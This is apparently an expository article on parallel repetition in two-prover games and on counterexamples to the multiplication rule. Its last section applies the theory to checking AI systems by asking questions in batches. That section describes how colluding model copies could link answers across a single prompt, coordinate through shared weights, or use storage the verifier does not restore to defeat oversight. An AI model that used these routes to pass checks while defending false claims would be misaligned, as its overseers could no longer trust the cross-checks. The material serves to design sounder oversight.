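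For 64-bit answers, log log s is 6, so log s / log log s is about 11. The Θ in the theorem hides a constant, so this doesn't show that some game with 64-bit answers resists eleven copies. When the two provers' answers total 64 bits, the coin-toss argument works only for lists of two numbers. It then guarantees a 1/2 chance of winning two copies, which is less than the 9/16 chance provers have if they play two copies of a game of value 3/4 separately. The argument therefore shows no gain from linking answers at this length. It does show a gain at 300 bits, where the provers win thirty copies with probability at least 1/8, compared with about one in 5,600 under the multiplication rule.

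Long answers don't by themselves make repetition less effective. If each prover in Feige's game had to add a thousand bits that the verifier ignored, log s would rise by 2,000 but the value of every batch would stay the same. In the list game, the extra length helps the provers because it lets them write down their questions from the other coordinates.

The number of possible questions has to grow too. All question pairs in the list game are equally likely, and for such games Verbitsky's bound depends only on the number of question pairs and the number of copies. So for any fixed k, a single number of copies is enough to reduce the value of every such game with k questions per prover and a value below 1 to 1/8 or less, however long the answers are.

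### How close is the upper bound?

For a fixed starting value and a fixed target, a number of copies proportional to log s is always enough, but in some games a number proportional to log s / log log s is not enough. These bounds differ by a factor of log log s, so Raz, in *A parallel repetition theorem*, calls his logarithmic dependence on the number of answers "almost the best possible". Barak, Rao and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Free Projection Games*, likewise describe the dependence on s as tight up to log log factors.

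The factor grows very slowly. It is about 8 for answers of 300 bits and only 20 for answers of a million bits. At these lengths the constants matter much more. Barak and colleagues proved a better upper bound for games with independent questions, such as the list game. If the value is 1 − ε, with ε below 1/2, then

val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε²/9) to the power n/(18 log s + 3).

For the 300-bit game with ε = 1/4, this guarantees that the provers' chance of success is below 1/8 after about 1.6 million copies. Holenstein's formula, which covers all games, requires about 240 million. The list strategy shows only that 30 copies are too few to get below 1/8. The number the verifier needs is between 30 and 1.6 million, and the log log s factor accounts for little of that range.

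Holenstein's refinement, which replaces log s with a smaller quantity in some games, can't remove the dependence on answer length here. If that quantity stayed bounded as the lists grew, his formula would imply that a fixed number of copies was enough for all of these games. The quantity must therefore grow at least in proportion to log s / log log s. Rao's bound in *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound* doesn't involve log s, but it requires that one prover's answer leave the other only one acceptable answer. It doesn't apply to the list game, where a typical list from Alice leaves about half of Bob's lists acceptable.

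The missing factor comes from the number of bits needed to write down a question. Each coordinate adds one number to each prover's list, which takes 2 log k bits in all, and the coin-toss argument needs k to be larger than r. If a similar game worked with a much smaller k, each coordinate would take fewer bits and the gap would narrow. By Verbitsky's theorem, k has to grow with r, but his bound falls so slowly that it does not rule out a k far smaller than r.

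In 2014, Braverman and Garg still described Feige and Verbitsky's example as leaving a gap of log log s for games of constant value. Nobody appears to have closed that gap since, and the newer proof by Bhangale and colleagues gives weaker bounds.

### Games with a small value

For games whose value tends to zero, Braverman and Garg closed the gap up to a constant in the exponent. Their upper bound for a game of small value β, which is β to the power Ω(n log(1/β)/log s), requires β to be at least 1/s. This condition holds if every question pair has a winning pair of answers, because provers who answer at random then win with probability at least 1/s. The value can be lower only if some question pairs have no winning answers, like (1, 1) in Fortnow's game. Whatever the provers do, the probability that no coordinate contains such a pair is exactly the product of the probabilities for the individual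 coordinates. Braverman and Garg use this to show that when β is below 1/s, the value of the batch is at most β to the power Ω(n), which matches the multiplication rule up to a constant in the exponent.

If β is a fixed power of 1/s, the upper bound also has the form β to the power Ω(n). It is then clearly tight, because playing the copies separately always wins with probability βⁿ. The harder case is a game whose value is small but much larger than any fixed power of 1/s, where the bound allows the provers to do far better than βⁿ. To show that they sometimes can, Braverman and Garg returned to the list game and changed three parameters:

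- the lists have r = k^(1/3) numbers;
- the table allows a fraction of at least 1/(2k^(1/5)) of all pairs;
- no block has more than a fraction 1/k^(1/10) of its entries allowed.

By the √δ argument, the value of one copy is at most k^(−1/20). Provers who send their questions as lists win r parallel copies with probability at least 1/(2k^(1/5)). This bound is half the probability of winning four independent games of value k^(−1/20), even though r grows without limit.

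The exponent in the upper bound is n log(1/β)/log s. Since β lies between 1/(2k^(1/5)) and k^(−1/20), log(1/β) is within a constant factor of log k. The answer length, log s, is about 2r log k, so the factors of log k cancel and leave a constant times n/r. The list strategy also wins with probability β to the power of a constant times n/r, so the upper and lower bounds have the same form. For games of constant value, log(1/β) is a constant, so the log k in the answer length does not cancel and appears as the log log s in the gap.

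The constants are again enormous. Braverman and Garg prove the upper bound for β up to 2⁻²⁰, with an exponent of n log(1/β)/log s divided by four million. For k^(−1/20) to be as small as 2⁻²⁰, k must be at least 2⁴⁰⁰, at which point each list contains about 10⁴⁰ numbers. The result settles how the number of copies must grow with the answer length in this range, but it gives no usable figure for games small enough to play.

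## Where does parallel repetition do better, and where does it fail outright?

In Feige and Verbitsky's games, the number of copies a verifier needs grows with the length of the answers. This can't happen in projection games, where one designated prover's answer leaves the other at most one acceptable answer. The clause test is an example, because Alice's three values determine the only value that Bob can give. In *Parallel Repetition in Projection Games and a Concentration Bound*, Rao proved that if a projection game has value 1 − ε, then

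val(Gⁿ) ≤ (1 − ε/2) to the power αεn,

where the constant α is the same for all projection games. This has the form (1 − ε²) to the power Ω(n) and doesn't contain log s. For a game of value 0.99 with 200 bits of answers, ε² is one in 10,000. The corresponding quantity in Holenstein's bound, ε³/log s, is one in 200 million.

### Why projection helps

In Holenstein's proof, the provers' common record includes up to m log s bits of answers from the m games they are assumed to have won. Rao showed that in a projection game a few lists of answers account for nearly all the wins, so the record can be much shorter.

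Suppose that, whatever Alice answers, only one list of Bob's answers can win, and that the provers win the m games with probability γ once the recorded questions are fixed. A list is common if Bob gives it with probability at least γ/100, so at most 100/γ lists are common. If the winning list is not common, Bob gives it with probability below γ/100, so common lists account for at least 99% of the wins. If m is 10, Bob's answers have 100 bits each and γ is 1/1,000, he has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, but at most 100,000 are common, and specifying a common list takes about 17 bits.

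Rao's bound implies that some fixed number of copies is enough to reduce the value of every projection game with value 3/4 to below 1/8, so Feige and Verbitsky's games cannot all be projection games.

A verifier can, however, turn any two-prover game into a projection game. It sends Alice both questions and asks for both answers, then sends Bob one of the two questions, chosen at random. It accepts if Alice's answers win the original game and Bob's answer matches hers. Bob's answers form a strategy for the original game, and this strategy loses with probability at least ε. Whenever it loses, Alice must contradict Bob on at least one question to give winning answers, and the verifier checks that question with probability at least 1/2. So the new value is at most 1 − ε/2. Rao uses the same conversion for written proofs that a verifier reads in a few places.

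The conversion turns a list game of value 3/4 into a projection game of value at most 7/8, so a fixed number of copies is enough, however long the lists are. The list strategy no longer works because Bob receives some of the original Alice's questions and some of the original Bob's, and usually can't write down either list in full.

Provers can still gain by linking their answers in projection games. Feige's game is a projection game, since Bob must name Alice's bit if she passes and must pass if she names his.

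### When the value multiplies exactly

In an XOR game, each prover answers with one bit, and the verifier checks only whether the bits are equal. The best-known example is the CHSH game, which physicists use to test for entanglement. The verifier sends each prover a random bit. The answers must differ if both questions are 1 and must match otherwise. Provers who always answer 0 win with probability 3/4, the highest probability possible without entanglement.

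The provers can win two copies of the game with probability 5/8, compared with 9/16 if they play each copy separately (Kempe and Regev, 2009, *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*). One strategy that achieves this is for both provers to answer 0 in both games, except that Alice answers 1 in game 1 if both her questions are 1, and Bob answers 1 in game 2 if both of his are. This strategy wins both games on 10 of the 16 question combinations.

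Every XOR game also has a semidefinite bound, which is an upper limit on its value. To define it, write each answer as +1 or −1, so that the product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Let t(x, y) be the product that the verifier wants. The chance of winning is then

1/2 + 1/2 × the average of t(x, y) a(x) b(y).

The semidefinite bound is the maximum we get by replacing each number a(x) and b(y) with a vector of length 1, in any number of dimensions, and their product with the inner product of the vectors. It is at least as large as the original maximum, because +1 and −1 are vectors of length 1 in one dimension. The bound is named after semidefinite programming, an efficient method for computing it. In the CHSH game, Alice's vectors can point at 0° and 90° and Bob's at 45° and −45°. Each of the four terms is then cos 45°, or about 0.707, and the bound is about 0.854.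 For games with more possible answers, a similar bound uses one vector for each combination of question and answer.

Unlike the value, the semidefinite bound multiplies exactly, so the bound for n copies is the bound for one copy to the power n. If a game's value equals this bound, its value also multiplies, because the value of n copies is never below val(G)ⁿ and can't exceed the bound, which is also val(G)ⁿ.

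Entangled provers can always reach the semidefinite bound in an XOR game, so parallel repetition is perfect for them, meaning that their best chance of winning every game is the product of their best chances of winning each one. *Strong Parallel Repetition Theorem for Quantum XOR Proof Systems* (Cleve, Unger and colleagues, 2007) proved this even for batches that mix different XOR games. Entangled provers' best chance of winning two copies of the CHSH game is 0.854², or about 0.73, even if they link their answers across the copies.

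A repeated game can be a useful test even without perfect parallel repetition. Rao also proved that when provers without entanglement play many copies of any two-prover game G, their chance of winning a fraction noticeably above val(G) is exponentially small. A verifier can therefore play many CHSH games and accept if the provers win at least 80% of them, which provers without entanglement almost never do. Entangled provers who play each game separately almost always pass.

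### The odd cycle game

Under the multiplication rule, about 1/ε copies bring the value down substantially. Rao's bound guarantees this only after about 1/ε² copies, which is far more when the provers can almost always win a single copy. Raz showed in *A Counterexample to Strong Parallel Repetition* that a game can require about 1/ε² copies, even if its answers are only one bit long.

The provers claim that they can colour a ring of m nodes, where m is odd, with two colours so that neighbours always differ. This is impossible. The verifier sends Alice a random node. It sends Bob the same node with probability 1/2 and each of the two neighbouring nodes with probability 1/4. To win, the provers must answer with the same colour if they receive the same node and with different colours if they receive neighbours.

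If Alice and Bob use the same colouring, some pair of neighbours has the same colour, and the verifier asks about that pair with probability 1/(2m). If their colourings differ at some node, the verifier asks both about that node with probability 1/(2m). They therefore lose with probability at least 1/(2m), and they lose with exactly that probability if they use the same colouring and alternate colours around the ring.

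If the provers play n copies separately, they lose at least one with probability about n/(2m), as long as n is much smaller than m. Raz's strategy reduces this to order √n/m. For each game, each prover chooses a bad edge, whose two ends get the same colour, and alternates colours around the rest of the ring. They lose that game only if they choose different bad edges or the verifier asks about the one they both chose.

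In a single game, the provers can do no better than to choose the bad edge beforehand. In a batch of n games, they choose the bad edges after seeing their questions. For each game, each prover gives every edge a probability roughly proportional to the square of its distance from his or her node, so the bad edge is rarely close to that node. Their nodes are at most one step apart, so Alice's probabilities are close to Bob's. They then use a shared random list to draw all n bad edges at once, as Holenstein's provers do to agree on a record.

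In a single game, the two provers' distributions differ by order 1/m. If they drew the bad edges separately for each game, their n chances of a mismatch would add up to order n/m. Drawing all the edges together again makes their losses coincide. The squares of the differences then add up to order n/m², so the combined distributions differ only by order √n/m.

Under the multiplication rule, 1,388 copies would bring the value below 1/2 for a ring of 1,001 nodes. If the provers use Raz's strategy, the verifier needs on the order of a million. In longer batches, the provers can apply the strategy to separate blocks, each with a number of copies proportional to m², and win every copy with probability at least (1 − ε²) to the power O(n), where O(n) means at most a constant times n. This matches Rao's bound up to the constant in the exponent. The odd cycle game is both an XOR game and a projection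 game, so ε² cannot be replaced by ε in a bound for all games of either type. However, Barak and colleagues proved a bound with ε for projection games in which the two questions are independent.

Entangled provers lose one copy of the odd cycle game with probability only on the order of 1/m², and their chance of winning every copy in a batch is exactly the product of their chances of winning each one. In a long batch, provers without entanglement therefore do about as well per copy as entangled provers, up to a constant factor.

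Perfect repetition for entangled provers does not extend far beyond XOR games. Kempe and Regev describe a similar game in which the provers colour a line of m nodes. Neighbours must have the same colour, but the two ends must have different ones. Even entangled provers lose a single copy with probability of order 1/m, but their chance of winning all of m² copies played in parallel is still above a fixed positive constant. A version with three possible answers also has the property that each answer from one prover leaves exactly one acceptable answer for the other.

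### A game that never gets harder

In all the games so far, a long enough batch makes the provers very likely to lose. Holmgren and Yang, in *(A Counterexample to) Parallel Repetition for Non-Signaling Multi-Player Games*, found a three-player game in which it doesn't. The verifier sends a 1 to two players chosen at random and a 0 to the third. To win, the two who receive a 1 must answer with different bits.

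With a fixed plan, the players win with probability at most 2/3, because three bits cannot all differ from one another. The same limit applies to non-signalling players, whose answers may be linked in any way that doesn't reveal the other players' questions. If all three received a 1, any two of them would have to behave as they would if the third had received a 0, and at most two of the three pairs can give different answers at once.

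Holmgren and Yang's behaviour for n copies works as follows. With probability 2/3, the two players who receive a 1 give different answers in every game. Otherwise, their answers match in every game. The answers are otherwise random. The players win all n games with probability 2/3, however large n is.

This behaviour must be consistent even for questions the verifier never asks. If all three players receive a 1 in some game, they choose one player at random. That player disagrees with each of the others in every game where both receive a 1, while the other two agree with each other. Each pair still disagrees with probability 2/3, so no two players can tell from their own answers what the third received.

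With two non-signalling players, Holenstein's bound guarantees that repetition works whenever the value of one game is below 1. With three players, each pair's behaviour must also be consistent with that of the other pairs. In this game, any two players could always disagree if there were no third player, but all three pairs cannot disagree at once. The failure also depends on the verifier never asking some combinations of questions. If every combination has a positive probability, the non-signalling value falls exponentially for any number of players. A verifier can add the missing combinations as dummy questions, but Holmgren and Yang point out that the value may then fall too slowly to be useful when there are many possible questions.

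### Three or more players without non-signalling powers

Players who have only a shared plan cannot maintain their chance of winning Holmgren and Yang's game as more copies are played in parallel. *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* credits Feige with showing that their best chance of winning every copy is still 2/3 for three copies, but later work proved that it eventually falls exponentially.

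Nobody has proved that, for every game with three or more players, the chance of winning all the rounds falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows. The only bound that covers all these games is still Verbitsky's, which shrinks very slowly. In October 2026, Braverman and Minzer proved exponential decay for all XOR games with any number of players, where the verifier checks only the sum of the answers. Braverman, Khot and colleagues (2024) had already proved it for multiplayer projection games. Bhangale and colleagues report that earlier work had also proved it for connected games. A game is connected if you can get from any combination of questions the verifier might ask to any other by changing one player's question at a time, using only combinations the verifier might ask.

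For many other games, the known bounds are weaker. In *Improved Parallel Repetition for GHZ-Supported Games via Spreadness*, Liu, Lovett and Mittal (2026) studied all three-player games whose questions are three bits with an even sum. They proved that if such a game has value below 1, the value of n copies is at most exp(−nᶜ) for some positive constant c. Earlier bounds for these games shrank only like a power of 1/n.

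### Provers with limited computing power

An argument is a proof system that is sound only if the prover cannot perform certain computations, such as breaking an encryption scheme. In *Does Parallel Repetition Lower the Error in Computationally Sound Protocols?*, Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor (1997) proved that repetition reduces the error of arguments with up to three messages. But for any number of copies, they constructed a four-message argument whose error stays at about 1/2 when that many copies run in parallel.

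The version for two copies works like this:

1. The verifier encrypts a random bit and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover sends back a different encrypted bit.
3. The verifier reveals its bit and the randomness it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover does the same, and the verifier accepts if the two bits are equal.

An honest prover has a key that lets it read the verifier's encrypted bit. A cheating prover lacks the key, and the encryption scheme prevents it from turning the verifier's message into a different encryption of the same bit, so it succeeds only about half the time. But if the verifier runs two copies at once, the prover can send each encrypted bit back in the other copy. The verifier then reveals both bits, and the prover repeats what was revealed. It passes both copies if the two bits are equal, which again happens half the time.

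For n copies, the prover has to send n − 1 encrypted bits in each copy, and the verifier checks that their sum has the same parity as its own bit. The messages therefore get longer as n grows, as the answers do in Feige and Verbitsky's games. The cheating prover uses the verifier's messages from the other copies to pass all n tests whenever the sum of the verifier's n bits is even.

The provers in a two-prover game are isolated, so neither receives the other's question. Here, only encryption hides the verifier's bit, so the prover can use the encrypted bit in another copy even though it cannot read it. The verifier then reveals the bit before the prover's last message, whereas the provers in a one-round game learn nothing new after they answer.

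### Proofs written down in advance

*On Parallel Repetition of PCPs* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2023) shows that repetition can even make cheating easier in probabilistically checkable proofs, where the verifier reads a few places in a fixed string instead of questioning provers.

Suppose the string gives one of three colours to each of four nodes, and every two nodes are supposed to have different colours. The verifier picks one of the six pairs at random and reads both colours. At least one pair shares a colour, so a false proof passes with probability at most 5/6.

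To repeat the test n times in parallel, the verifier uses a longer string, with an entry of n colours for every list of n nodes. It picks n random pairs and reads only two entries, one for the list of lower-numbered nodes and one for the list of higher-numbered nodes. A node can have different colours in different entries.

A cheating prover can assign colour 0 to every position in lists that contain node 1, and colour 1 to every position in all other lists. The list of higher-numbered nodes never contains node 1, so if at least one of the verifier's pairs contains node 1, the two entries differ in every position and the proof passes. Half of the six pairs contain node 1, so the proof passes with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which tends to 1 as n grows.

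A better string raises the error as soon as a second copy is added. Suppose nodes 1 to 4 are assigned the colours 0, 1, 2 and 2, and each entry holds the lowest colour assigned to any node in its list. With two copies, the proof fails only if the verifier picks the pair of nodes 3 and 4 both times, so it passes with probability 35/36. With n copies, it passes with probability 1 − 6⁻ⁿ.

This test reads a single string instead of questioning two separate provers. Two provers could pass even a single test every time if one always answered 0 and the other always answered 1. A single string prevents this because node 2, for example, has only one colour, whether the verifier reads it as the lower or the higher node of a pair. In the repeated test, a list's role is often clear from the list itself, so the string can hold the answers that two provers would give.

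This is also why the dummy-question proof that val(Gⁿ) ≤ val(G) doesn't apply. The correct dummy questions depend on whether the verifier is reading a node as the lower or the higher one, so a string with only one entry per node can't use them.

Chiesa and colleagues proved that repetition drives the error to zero exactly when separate provers, one for each place the verifier reads, could not pass the original test with certainty. They also found a repair that works for every such proof whose original error v is below 1. If the same place comes up more than once across the copies, the verifier checks that its symbol in the string is the same each time. This check requires no additional reading, and it reduces the error to at most a constant times vⁿ, where the constant does not depend on n.

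## What do the counterexamples mean for questioning AI systems in batches?

Developers sometimes check an AI system by putting questions to a second system, or to a second copy of the same one, and comparing the answers. *HEDGE* (2025) describes methods that use disagreement between models, or between repeated answers from one model, to detect hallucinations, which are confident but false statements. If both systems may be defending the same false claim, such a check is a two-prover game, and its strength depends on how the questions reach them. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, offers three ways of asking, and each matches a case from the theory:

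| Way of asking n questions | What each answer can depend on | Limit on the chance of passing all n |
|---|---|---|
| All in one prompt | every question in the batch | can be above val(G)ⁿ |
| One after another in the same conversation | this question and the earlier ones | val(G)ⁿ |
| Each in a new context | this question only | val(G)ⁿ |

The limits of val(G)ⁿ hold if the verifier draws the question pairs independently and the two systems cannot exchange messages. Putting all n questions in a single prompt saves computing time because the model processes any shared background once instead of n times.

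### Cross-checks modelled on two-prover proofs

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained language models to play a two-prover game about computer code. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. It could question two stronger GPT-4o provers, which shared a goal but could not talk to each other. The verifier's accuracy was around 11% higher than that of a verifier trained alone, but a single prover helped about as much. The second prover helped more in the worst cases. Over ten runs of the game on each test program, the two-prover version had the fewest programs on which the verifier was wrong every time.

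In a simpler task about comparing graphs, verifiers learned to use one prover but gained nothing from two. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the two-prover method being harder to learn. They warn against treating the work in its current form as a guarantee of safety. Their provers dealt with one program at a time, so the experiments did not test questioning in batches.

Other proposals rely on at least one system being trustworthy. In AI debate, two systems argue for different answers, and the method assumes that one of them is truthful. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025) describes a cross-check of several models that works if one of them is aligned and the models' outputs overlap enough. A two-prover game makes no such assumption, since both provers may be lying to support the same claim.

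### Copies of a model already share a strategy

Provers may agree on a strategy before the questions arrive. Two copies of one model can coordinate without such an agreement, because they have the same weights and, apart from random sampling, respond to the same text in the same way. In Fortnow's game both provers follow the same rule, so one program run twice could play it. Different models can also coordinate to some extent. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on tasks that reward two players for making the same choice. The models often did as well as humans or better without communicating, and models from the same family matched each other more often.

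val(G) already allows for a shared strategy, so sharing one does not by itself break the multiplication rule, but it does make some cross-checks worthless. If the verifier asks both systems the same question and checks only that the answers match, two systems with the same false story always pass. The value of that game is 1, so asking more questions, in a batch or one at a time, does not lower the systems' chance of passing. The clause test avoids this problem because Alice's three values must also make the clause true.

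Models often give the same false answer without any strategy for doing so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to a figure quoted in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 difficult science questions. On one of those six, all four gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

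Multiplying error rates across models therefore goes wrong for a different reason than multiplying them across questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that six frontier models used as judges provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. Software engineers had the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program and their outputs are put to a vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the original reliability model assumed the versions fail independently, but their failures were strongly correlated in an experiment.

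### What a single prompt changes

A language model reads all the questions in a prompt before it writes any answers, so its first answer can depend on the last question. Feige's strategy likewise requires Bob to see both of his questions before answering.

A model's answer to one question can depend on the other questions in the batch. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) measured this effect in 22 models that answer questions about images. Of the questions the models answered correctly in isolation, they got 14.4% wrong when other questions about the same image came first, and 28.3% wrong when the earlier questions were about a different image. This is ordinary interference, and it doesn't show that models use the other questions to pass a check.

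*SCBO* (2026) uses the dependence between answers to simulate social surveys. When a model predicts one person's answers in a batch, it can base later predictions on earlier ones and so exploit correlations between the person's answers. A cross-examiner wants to avoid such correlations, because they can make a batch easier to pass than separate questions.

### Why a measured pass rate is not enough

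If two systems defending false claims pass half of all single questions, it does not follow that they pass ten questions in one prompt with probability 1/1,024. Their measured pass rate reflects the strategy they happened to use, which may be worse than the best possible strategy, whose success probability is val(G). In Feige's game, if each prover tosses one coin to decide whether to pass and another to decide what to guess, they win a single game with probability 1/4. Squaring this gives 1/16 for two games, but the best strategy wins both with probability 1/2.

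The estimate can fail even without linked answers, because the pass rate may differ between claims. If the systems pass each question with probability 3/4 on half of the claims and 1/4 on the other half, their average pass rate is 1/2. Even with every question in a new context, they would pass all ten questions on a claim about 2.8% of the time, 29 times the estimate. The product bound applies to each claim separately, using the value of that claim's game.

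*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws this distinction in its review of earlier work, which notes whether each guarantee covers every prover strategy or only an average over tasks. For an open-ended question with a free-text answer, val(G) may be impossible to calculate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which tests a questioning method on off-the-shelf language models, acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over to its setting.

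The counterexamples don't imply that real systems will pass batches more often than estimated. Interference between questions might make them pass less often. To learn how particular models behave, a developer has to test them on whole batches. A guarantee requires an upper bound on val(Gⁿ).

### Checks that score each answer separately

Many checks do not require a perfect batch. *Cross-Examiner* (2025), for example, asks a model yes-or-no questions about its own explanation and checks whether each reply is consistent with it. When a verifier scores two systems on each reply in this way, linking their answers across questions cannot raise their average score above val(G), because their chance of winning any single coordinate is at most val(G).

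Linking can still mislead a verifier about how precise that average is. Feige's provers win either both games or neither, so 1,000 batches of two games give 1,000 independent results, not 2,000. The verifier should treat each batch as one observation when calculating a margin of error.

If the systems pass by reaching a certain score, the threshold has to be high enough to account for linked answers. *Quantum information advantage based on Bell inequalities* (2026) gives a bound for the CHSH game, which provers without entanglement win with probability at most 3/4. Their chance of winning at least a fraction 0.809 + ε of n parallel games is at most e^(−2ε²n). With 1,000 games and a pass mark of 85%, the bound is about 3.5%. It uses 0.809 instead of 0.75 because its proof relies on the chance of winning all k games in any chosen group being at most 0.809^k, even with linked answers.

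### Has any experiment shown models linking their answers?

No published experiment appears to have shown AI models linking their answers across a batch to pass a cross-check more often. The interference results concern accuracy. Aharon and colleagues tested whether models make matching choices, not whether they make their successes on different questions coincide.

Feige's game would provide a simple test of whether AI systems link their answers across games in a batch. Systems that answer each game separately win two games with probability at most 1/4, whatever strategy they share. If they won both clearly more often than that over many batches, they would have to be linking their answers. A lower win rate would not rule out linking by other models or under other conditions.

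### Keeping the questions apart

The surest safeguard is to put each question to a new instance that sees nothing else. This amounts to using a new pair of provers for every game, which is hard to arrange with people but often easy with software. The verifier has to prevent instances that answer different questions from sharing information, as well as the two whose answers it compares.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, turn this into a formal proof system. The verifier saves a snapshot of a model's state and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. A single model can then play both provers if the verifier labels each question with the prover it is meant for. Guan and colleagues prove that any multi-prover proof can be converted this way without increasing the soundness error. The eight-clause test,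 which needs 109 rounds to bring the error below 1%, would take 218 questions to one restored model.

They also construct a proof for calculations that consult a source such as human judgment many times, as long as changing a small fraction of its replies would not change the result. One run accepts a false result with probability at most 1/3. The verifier restores the model to its initial state before each run, so the error after R runs is at most 3⁻ᴿ, and 26 runs bring it below one in a trillion. Their experiment, which used a small image classifier as the source, measured the resources needed for checking, not how models cheat. It did not count the work of saving and restoring the model's state, though for a real model each restore means copying that state.

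The guarantee fails if the model can write to storage that the verifier does not restore, such as a file or an external database. Even ten bits of communication could cancel the benefit of ten independent questions that each halve the error. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) notes that a verifier cannot check from the answers whether a prover has no memory or whether two provers are independent, so practical uses always require some trust. A verifier that runs the models on its own machines can do more to enforce these conditions than one that accesses them through another company's service.

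Asking the questions in sequence also preserves the product bound, even if each system remembers the whole conversation. For this to hold, the verifier must draw every question pair independently, reveal no question early and keep the two systems apart until the end. If the verifier bases follow-up questions on earlier answers, the pairs are no longer independent. The bound then holds only if the systems' chance of passing each new round is at most val(G), regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

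A single prompt can satisfy the same condition if the software controls what each answer can depend on. To reduce interference, *Read Together, Answer Apart* lets the model use earlier questions when it reads each question, but hides all the other questions while it writes an answer. Each answer can then depend on earlier questions but not on later ones. Once the earlier questions are fixed, the two systems' answers to the next pair form an ordinary strategy for a single game, so the argument for sequential play applies. Both systems would have to run with this restriction, which ordinary chat services do not offer.

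A verifier who has to use unrestricted batches needs more questions. In Feige's game, twice as many are enough, but other games need far more. Braverman and Minzer note that for three or more systems, it is still a conjecture that the chance of success decays exponentially in every game.

### Free-text answers

The general guarantee for batches weakens as answers get longer. Hammond and Adam-Day allowed messages of up to 150 words. If each word came from a vocabulary of about 33,000, a pair of 150-word messages would hold about 4,500 bits, compared with two bits for a pair of yes-or-no answers. By Holenstein's formula, a batch with the longer answers would need about 2,250 times as many questions for the same guarantee.

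Most of those bits may have no effect on the verdict, but the verifier can rarely prove that the provers can't exploit them as they do in the list game. Yes-or-no questions keep the guarantee as strong as possible. Rao's bound for projection games doesn't depend on answer length, and neither does the product bound that applies when each question is asked in a new context.
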